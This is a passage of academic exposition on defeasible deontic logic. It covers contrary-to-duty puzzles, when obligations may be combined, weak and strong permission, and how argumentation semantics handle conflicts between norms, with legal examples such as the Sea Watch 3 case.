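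David Makinson's Möbius strip is a loop of three conditional norms: inviting Bob to dinner creates a duty to invite Alice, inviting Alice creates a duty to invite Carol, and inviting Carol creates a duty not to invite Bob. A host who has invited Bob and follows all three norms therefore ends up with a duty not to invite him. The expected answer is that the host ought to invite Alice and Carol. Standard deontic logic yields only the duty to invite Alice if each norm has a fact as its condition, and only the duty not to invite Bob if each whole conditional is obligatory instead. Governatori and Rotolo merge the norms that apply when Carol and Bob are invited into ¬b ⊗ a. Inviting all three guests is then sub-ideal, while leaving out Alice or Carol breaks a norm without repair. Their printed derivation omits the condition that Carol is invited, which their own introduction rule would keep, but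 restoring it does not change the result.

### Pragmatic oddity

The last puzzle, from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, contains no contradiction. Its premises are that there should be no dog, that if there is a dog, there should be a warning sign, and that there is a dog. Standard deontic logic proves O¬d and Os and combines them into O(¬d ∧ s), so every ideal world has a warning sign but no dog.

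Prakken and Sergot conclude that the two obligations differ in kind. The duty to put up a sign presupposes a context in which someone has already violated the ban on dogs. They write this duty as O_d s, where the subscript d marks that context. Os does not follow from O_d s, so there is no ordinary obligation to combine with O¬d.

Governatori and colleagues accept both as ordinary obligations and reject only their conjunction, because nobody could comply with it. This reason is too broad, since the dog's presence makes it impossible to comply with O¬d even on its own. The conjunction is different because one of its duties depends on the violation of the other. Banning all combinations of obligations would also avoid the oddity, but it would block harmless ones, such as a duty to carry a licence and wear a seat belt. Governatori and colleagues therefore follow Parent and van der Torre in combining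 obligations only when neither depends on a violation of the other.

Governatori and Rotolo first turned this idea into a proof condition in 2019. The line +∂O a ∧ b may be added to a proof if:

- +∂O a and +∂O b are already in the proof;
- +∂¬b does not appear before +∂O a;
- +∂¬a does not appear before +∂O b.

In the dog example, the rule d ⇒O s cannot yield Os until the proof contains d. The violation therefore always comes before the second obligation in the proof, and the logic refutes O(¬d ∧ s). The condition also covers indirect dependence, as when b is obligatory only because the violation of a defeats a rule that would have supported the opposite obligation.

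The condition does not distinguish primary obligations from secondary ones. Suppose a code contains the chains a ⊗ b and c ⊗ d, and someone violates a and c. The obligations b and d can be combined because they come from different violations. The obligations a and d can also be combined, although a is a primary obligation and d is a reparation.

### When the order of the proof matters

This condition relies on the order of lines as evidence of dependence, and the order can mislead. Consider two rules and the fact ¬a:

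r1: ⇒O a ⊗ b

r2: ⇒O b

Rule r2 makes b obligatory whatever happens to a, so O(a ∧ b) ought to hold. But r1 also supports b once a has been violated, and the following two proofs are both correct:

| Line | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +∂¬a, a fact | +∂O a, from r1 |
| 2 | +∂O a, from r1 | +∂O b, from r2 |
| 3 | +∂O b, from r1 | +∂¬a, a fact |
| 4 | −∂O a ∧ b | +∂O a ∧ b |

No single proof can contain both conclusions, but the theory as a whole supports both. The problem can spread to other conclusions when a conjunctive obligation is a condition of another rule. If O(a ∧ b) triggers a duty not to do c, and an unranked rule requires c, then Oc is provable in the first proof and refuted in the second.

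The 2022 version replaces the test of order with a test of deletion. To check whether Ob depends on the violation of a, the logic removes ¬a from the facts, deletes the rules that could establish ¬a, and tests whether Ob is still provable. If it is, Ob does not depend on the violation. A conjunctive obligation holds if each of its parts is provable in the full theory and remains provable when the violations of all the other parts are deleted.

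In the example, deleting ¬a prevents r1 from reaching b, but r2 still proves Ob. No fact or rule establishes ¬b, so Oa still holds too, and O(a ∧ b) holds regardless of the order of the steps. Without r2, Ob would fail the test. As written, the definition also deletes prescriptive rules that have the violation anywhere in their heads, so it would remove ⇒O b ⊗ ¬a, which supports b without any violation of a. The paper's explanation suggests that the definition is meant to delete only what could make the violation true.

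Every pair of obligations in a group can pass the test even when the whole group fails it. Suppose a and b are obligatory, violating either one makes c obligatory, and someone violates both. The obligation to do c still holds if only one violation is deleted, so O(a ∧ c) and O(b ∧ c) hold, as does O(a ∧ b). It no longer holds if both are deleted, so O(a ∧ b ∧ c) fails.

Governatori and colleagues show that the test takes polynomial time. For a theory with n atoms, r rules and m conjunctive obligations of at most k parts each, they estimate that the extra work is on the order of m × k × n × r. This count includes only one pass for each reduced theory, though a reduced theory may contain conjunctive obligations that need further deletions. The algorithm checks only the conjunctions that appear in the rules and any others that a user asks about, because the number of possible conjunctions grows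 exponentially with the number of literals. They acknowledge that the algorithm is not optimal, but they expect real codes to contain few conjunctive obligations, each with few parts.

### How rival systems handle the same puzzles

Several rival logics avoid contradiction by dropping an obligation once someone violates it. Gupta and colleagues represent obligations as constraints on possible worlds and remove a constraint once it is violated. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires every derived obligation to be consistent with the facts. This settles Chisholm's paradox by removing Jones's duty to go once he has stayed at home. Defeasible deontic logic instead keeps that duty (Oh), so it can identify the violation and attach consequences to it.

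*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* uses answer set programming with weak constraints, which add a penalty to any solution that violates them. The solver tries different combinations of obligatory and forbidden acts and keeps the solutions with the lowest penalties, with the norms ranked by importance. A contrary-to-duty norm adds a penalty if the agent does the forbidden act and the second duty is missing. The encoding can also state that one act entails another, which the 2006 chains cannot do. But it excludes any solution in which the agent does something forbidden, so it represents a violated prohibition only as a penalty.

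Cabalar and colleagues keep the violated obligation and relax axiom D instead. In their system, an act can be both obligatory and forbidden if the facts settle whether it happens. Their example is a cottage that must have no fence, or a white one if it has a fence at all. If the owner builds a fence, the ban remains, the fence must be white, and a further rule makes the fence itself obligatory because a white fence is a fence. The same approach would let Forrester's Smith have both a duty to kill and a duty not to. Defeasible deontic logic never proves both duties if its superiority relation is acyclic, so it has to leave out the inference or rank the rules. The greater freedom of Cabalar and colleagues' system also makes computation harder. Deciding whether one of their programs has a solution is NP-complete, even when no rule has a disjunction as its conclusion.

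Logics that rank possible worlds from better to worse have traditionally handled violations well but exceptions badly. To address this, Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, ranks worlds separately by how ideal and how normal they are. He also defines when one norm overrides another, whereas Governatori and Rotolo rely on a list of priorities. The overriding norm must have a more specific condition and an incompatible requirement, and it must still be possible to comply with the general norm when that condition holds. A norm requiring people to eat asparagus with their fingers can therefore override a general ban on eating with fingers, because someone served asparagus could still use a fork. "If you kill, kill gently" cannot override "do not kill", because anyone who meets its condition violates the general norm.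 Parent leaves priorities based on the importance of norms, rather than their specificity, to future work.

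## Permission by silence and permission by rule

People may walk past a building site because no norm forbids it. The public may not enter the site, but a surveyor may, because a norm lets authorised staff in. Deontic logicians call the first kind of permission weak and the surveyor's kind strong. Standard deontic logic does not distinguish them, because it defines Pq as ¬O¬q.

Governatori and colleagues trace the definition of permission as the absence of a prohibition to G.H. von Wright's work of 1951, and the distinction between weak and strong permission to his 1963 book. They reject the definition because many explicit permissions, especially in law, are exceptions to a prohibition already in force, and the definition turns such an exception into a contradiction. An explicit permission can also be useful where no prohibition exists, because it can stop a later one from taking effect.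 Under the definition, enacting a permission in advance would change nothing.

### Weak permission

In defeasible deontic logic, q is weakly permitted when the theory proves −∂O ~q. The lack of a proof that q is forbidden is not enough. In a theory whose only rule is the circular O¬p ⇒O ¬p, for example, p is neither forbidden nor weakly permitted.

Weak permission does not require silence about the act either. Suppose a park has two norms:

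r1: Park, Vehicle ⇒O ¬Enter

r2: Park, Emergency ⇒O Enter

An ambulance arrives in an emergency, so both rules apply, and neither has priority. Rule r1 supports O¬Enter but does not defeat r2, so −∂O ¬Enter holds. Likewise, r2 does not defeat r1, so −∂O Enter holds. Entering and staying out are therefore both weakly permitted, although the park has no permissive norm, only two norms that impose duties.

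### Two ways to write an explicit permission

A prescriptive rule cannot properly express an explicit permission. Suppose drivers must not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign permits it, and someone encodes the exception as an obligation to make a U-turn. If neither rule has priority, the U-turn is only weakly permitted. If the exception has priority, every driver who reaches the sign must make a U-turn.

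The exception needs a rule that opposes the prohibition without creating a duty. Governatori and colleagues offer two, which they illustrate with a ban on driving at weekends when air pollution is high:

r1: Weekend, AirPollution ⇒O ¬UseCar

r2: Weekend, Emergency ⇝ UseCar

r2′: Emergency ⇒P UseCar

The defeater r2 blocks the ban, which leaves driving weakly permitted. The permissive rule r2′ can also establish P UseCar, if it has priority over r1. Governatori and colleagues show that defeaters can do the same after a small change to the definition of +∂P, which either adds defeaters to the rules that support a permission or makes them the only such rules. After either change, defeaters and permissive rules behave almost alike. Both attack prescriptive rules for the opposite act, and neither attacks a permission. The main remaining difference is that a permissive rule can list several permissions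 in order of preference, while a defeater has a single literal as its head.

With permissive rules, +∂P q may be the next line of a proof if Pq is a fact, or if all of the following hold:

- O~q and ¬Pq are not among the facts;
- some permissive rule for q is applicable;
- every prescriptive rule s for ~q is discarded, or some applicable rule t for q, of any type, has t > s.

Rules that permit ~q do not attack a permission of q, so a theory with ⇒P Enter and ⇒P ¬Enter proves both permissions. Lawyers would call entering optional. A person can use either permission, whereas no one could comply with two opposite duties.

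### How the kinds of permission relate

Strong permission implies weak permission. Proving Pq from rules requires defeating every applicable rule for O~q, and those defeats also establish −∂O ~q. An obligation implies weak permission of the same act, because a theory that proves Oq also proves −∂O ~q. Both results assume that the facts do not conflict and the superiority relation has no cycles.

An obligation does not imply strong permission. If a theory's only rule is ⇒O Enter, it proves both O Enter and −∂P Enter, because no permissive rule supports entering. This can cause trouble when another norm depends on a lack of permission. Suppose people without permission to enter must wait outside, encoded as ¬P Enter ⇒O WaitOutside. An officer with a duty to enter would then also have a duty to wait outside. Adding the rule O Enter ⇒P Enter prevents this.

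Weak permission alone cannot trigger a rule that has Pq among its conditions, because the rule applies only if +∂P q holds. If the rule should apply whenever q is not forbidden, its condition has to be ¬O~q, which −∂O ~q satisfies. Governatori and Rotolo (2025) observe in *Deontic Argumentation* that legal provisions typically use "permission" for both weak and strong permission. On their reading, the permission is strong when a provision grants it, and either strong or weak when it is a condition for applying the provision. Terms such as "authorised" or "not forbidden" can indicate one kind. Since every strong permission is also a weak one, a condition that either kind can satisfy requires only weak permission, so ¬O~q will usually be the right translation.

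### Permissions in order of preference

A permissive rule can have the head a ⊙ b, where a is the preferred permission and b the next one. The chain reaches b only once the theory proves −∂P a, which happens when an opposing duty defeats or blocks the permission to do a. A reparation chain moves on when someone violates a duty, but nobody can violate a permission, so ¬a is no reason to permit b. A chain can also begin with duties and end with permissions, as in a ⊗ b ⊙ c, but permissions cannot come before duties.

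Governatori and colleagues also describe the trigger as a proof of O¬a, which is a stricter test. If the rule that permits a and a rule that forbids it are unranked, each blocks the other. Under the less strict test, the chain then moves on to b even though a is not forbidden.

One of their examples starts from the Italian constitution's guarantee of equal treatment, which they take to allow exceptions for affirmative action. An employer with a single post must choose between a disabled man and a non-disabled woman, and the chain permits hiring the man as the first option and the woman as the second. If the man has been convicted of mafia membership, and the law forbids public institutions to hire people with such convictions, the first permission fails and the second takes effect. Governatori and colleagues expect the same result if the man withdraws his application. But his withdrawal does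 not forbid the employer to hire him, so the formal condition for moving to the second permission is not met and the chain stays at the first.

The same difficulty affects their encoding of section 504(c)(1) of the US Copyright Act. At any time before final judgment, a copyright owner may elect to recover statutory damages, generally between $750 and $30,000 for each work, instead of actual damages and profits. They encode this as:

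Infringement, BeforeJudgment ⇒P ActualDamages ⊙ StatutoryDamages

They read "instead" as making actual damages the default and statutory damages the second option. In an ordinary case, no norm opposes the recovery of actual damages, so the logic proves P ActualDamages. It then discards the rule for the second element and proves −∂P StatutoryDamages. The owner therefore has no explicit permission to recover statutory damages, even though the Act offers a choice in this situation. Weak permission is not enough, because the owner's right obliges the infringer to pay, and the absence of a prohibition creates no such obligation.

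A second rule can represent the owner's choice:

ElectStatutory ⇒O ¬ActualDamages

Once the owner elects statutory damages, this rule blocks the first permission and the chain reaches the second. The two rules together give the right remedy before and after the election. The freedom to elect needs its own permissive rule, because the chain expresses only a default and a fallback. Two separate permissive rules would represent the choice more directly, but would require a further norm to prevent the owner from recovering both kinds of damages.

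### Whether there are really two kinds

The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that permission has only one prescriptive sense, and that "weak" and "strong" merely describe how a permission arises within a system of norms. Governatori and colleagues reply that the distinction is needed because some permissions make sense only as exceptions to prohibitions, while others exist because there is no prohibition.

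This reply does not quite meet the objection, since Alchourrón and Bulygin could accept both descriptions and still say that the resulting permission is the same. The logic is fairly close to their view. Its only permission operator is P, which weak permission never establishes, and weak permission is a statement about what a theory demonstrably fails to prove. A better reply is that the two permissions affect other norms differently. In the park, a rule with the condition ¬O¬Enter applies to the ambulance, but a rule with the condition P Enter does not. If the two permissions were the same, these rules could not give different results. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that readers who side with Alchourrón and Bulygin may find this restrictive, and they offer an alternative definition under which either kind of permission satisfies the condition Pq.

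### Permission in input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre draw finer distinctions in input/output logic. This logic represents a norm as a pair (a, b), where a is the situation and b is what the norm requires or permits in it. The set G contains the duties, P contains the explicit permissions, and out(G) contains every pair that follows from G. An act x can have three kinds of permission in situation a:

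- It is negatively permitted if (a, ¬x) is not in out(G).
- It is statically permitted if (a, x) follows from G together with one explicit permission, treated as if it were a duty.
- It is dynamically permitted if adding the prohibition (a, ¬x) to G would also prohibit something that P explicitly permits.

Suppose a town explicitly permits residents to park overnight. Residents then have a static permission to park, because parking overnight entails parking. They also have a dynamic permission to park, because a ban on parking by residents would prevent them from parking overnight.

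Governatori and colleagues think their logic can express ideas similar to static and dynamic permission. For static permission, they would require a proof that makes essential use of a permissive rule. Static permission covers every duty, since whatever follows from G alone still follows when a permission is added, but in their logic a duty does not imply strong permission. For dynamic permission, they point out that an applicable permissive rule for an act blocks the proof of a new prohibition on that act, unless the prohibition has priority.

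A permissive rule protects only the act it names. Defeasible deontic logic works with literals and has no built-in connection between parking overnight and parking. If the town adds ⇒O ¬Park, the theory proves both O¬Park and P ParkOvernight without conflict. Adding the rule P ParkOvernight ⇒P Park would block the new ban. Input/output logic provides this connection automatically because its norms contain full propositional formulas. However, defeasible deontic logic allows obligations and permissions among a rule's conditions, whereas the inputs in input/output logic are always factual.

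Negative permission and weak permission differ when duties conflict, although Governatori and colleagues consider them the same. In the park example, the basic version of input/output logic derives both the duty to enter and the duty to stay out, so neither act is negatively permitted. Both acts are weakly permitted in defeasible deontic logic because it derives neither duty.

### Whether a conflict should produce a permission

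Governatori's *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (2024) explores this question with an example based on the rescue ship Sea Watch 3. Maritime law requires a ship near a vessel in distress to assist it. In 2019 the Italian government banned Sea Watch 3 from rescuing migrants in Italy's contiguous zone, a belt of sea near its coast. Under a third norm in the example, a ship that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear.

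Suppose Sea Watch 3 is near a migrant vessel in distress in that zone, and nothing settles which of the first two norms prevails. If the conflict produces no permission, the third norm does not apply and the crew may stay. If it produces a weak permission not to assist, and this is enough for the third norm to apply, the crew must leave. In the 2012 logic, the third norm applies if its condition is written as ¬O Assist, but not if it is written as P¬Assist. An Italian tribunal later held that maritime law prevailed in the actual case, although legal scholars disagreed about the proper course of action.

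Governatori and Rotolo argue that unresolved conflicts within one legal system should produce weak permissions. If both duties held, the law would punish people whatever they did. If a court chose one duty afterwards, it would apply a solution that people could not have known when they acted, which violates the principle that law should not be retroactive. They therefore conclude that neither duty holds, so both acts are weakly permitted.

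The argument is a good reason not to punish the crew for assisting or refusing to assist, but a much weaker reason to use the resulting permission to impose a new duty. A crew that must keep clear cannot carry out a rescue, so the third norm in effect settles the conflict in favour of the ban.

### Why three standard semantics lose the permission

A semantics determines which conclusions a set of rules supports. Governatori proved in 2024 that three widely used semantics never yield weak permission when two duties conflict. The first part of the proof concerns logic programming, where "not" means that a statement fails to hold. With obl for obligation and permw for weak permission, the relevant rules are:

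obl(a) ← not obl(¬a)

obl(¬a) ← not obl(a)

permw(a) ← not obl(¬a)

permw(¬a) ← not obl(a)

The first two rules express the conflict. Without their "not" conditions, they would make the same act both obligatory and forbidden. A constraint rules this out, so the program would have no model. The last two rules define weak permission.

Well-founded semantics allows statements to be true, false or undefined. The proof starts with every statement undefined. Each "not" condition is then undefined too, so the rules make nothing true or false and leave the assignment unchanged. An assignment that the rules leave unchanged is called a partial stable model, and the well-founded model is the partial stable model with the fewest true statements. The starting assignment has no true statements, so it is the well-founded model. Weak permission of a would require obl(¬a) to be false, but in this model obl(¬a)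 is undefined.

Stable semantics leaves nothing undefined. The program has two stable models. In one, obl(¬a) is false, so obl(a) and permw(a) are true. In the other, obl(a) is false, so obl(¬a) and permw(¬a) are true. Under the sceptical version, a conclusion holds only if it is true in both models, so neither weak permission holds. Accepting whatever is true in at least one model would restore both weak permissions, but also both duties.

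In the program, the rules for `obl(a)` and `permw(a)` have the same condition, so a semantics that accepts the weak permission to do `a` also accepts the duty to do it.

The second part of the proof concerns formal argumentation, in which arguments attack one another and a semantics determines which are accepted. Governatori gives every literal a default argument that it is weakly permitted. An argument for the opposite duty attacks this default, which cannot attack back. Grounded semantics first accepts the unattacked arguments, then repeatedly adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments. When the only rules are two opposite unconditional duties, the arguments for the duties attack each other, and each also attacks the weak permission to do the opposite. Every argument about the disputed act is therefore attacked, and grounded semantics accepts none. Stable semantics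 again gives two sets, each containing one duty and the matching weak permission, so neither permission is in both.

Governatori concludes that approaches using these semantics cannot properly model deontic reasoning as a whole. This follows only if an unresolved conflict ought to produce weak permissions. Someone who thinks the status of the disputed act should stay open could count the result in favour of grounded semantics. The proof also concerns norms written directly as program rules or arguments, so it does not rule out Governatori's own implementation in answer set programming, where a meta-program treats the norms as data.

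### The 2025 semantics

Governatori and Rotolo designed a new semantics, wp-semantics, to produce the missing permissions. It extends an earlier argumentation semantics for defeasible logic by adding conditions for weak permissions, and it tracks rejected arguments as well as accepted ones. An argument built from rules is rejected if one of its premises is rejected, or if an argument whose premises are all accepted attacks it. A weak permission is accepted when every argument for the opposite duty is rejected. An argument for a duty can therefore defeat another duty without being accepted itself.

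For Sea Watch 3, the construction goes through four stages, assuming that the third norm has weak permission as its condition:

1. The facts are accepted.
2. The arguments for assisting and for not assisting now have accepted premises. Each attacks the other, so both are rejected.
3. With both duties rejected, the weak permissions to assist and not to assist are accepted.
4. The permission not to assist triggers the third norm, so the duty to keep clear is accepted.

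The printed definition needs a correction. It accepts an argument from rules if its premises are accepted and all its attackers have been rejected. After stage 2, this would readmit both conflicting duties, since each one's attackers have been rejected. In their explanation and worked example, Governatori and Rotolo instead require the attackers' premises to fail, and their proofs rely on this stricter reading. They prove that every theory has exactly one set of accepted arguments, that no two arguments in the set attack each other, and that the set includes everything grounded semantics accepts.

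The new wp-semantics is less cautious than grounded semantics. Suppose the duty to assist would create a duty to land the rescued passengers in Italy, while a separate norm forbids landing them. Under grounded semantics, doubt about the duty to assist extends to the duty to land them, so the ban on landing is not accepted. Under wp-semantics, the duty to assist is rejected, so the argument for landing lacks a premise and the ban is accepted. Logicians call the first approach ambiguity propagation and the second ambiguity blocking. Governatori and Rotolo think legal reasoning uses both, although the two are generally incompatible.

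The definitions also leave out the superiority relation and both kinds of chain. Governatori and Rotolo expect wp-semantics to characterise defeasible deontic logic but have not proved that it does. It cannot exactly match the 2012 version of the logic unless one of them is changed, because the 2025 framework derives a permission from every obligation. Given only ⇒O Enter, the framework accepts the permission to enter, whereas the 2012 logic proves −∂P Enter.
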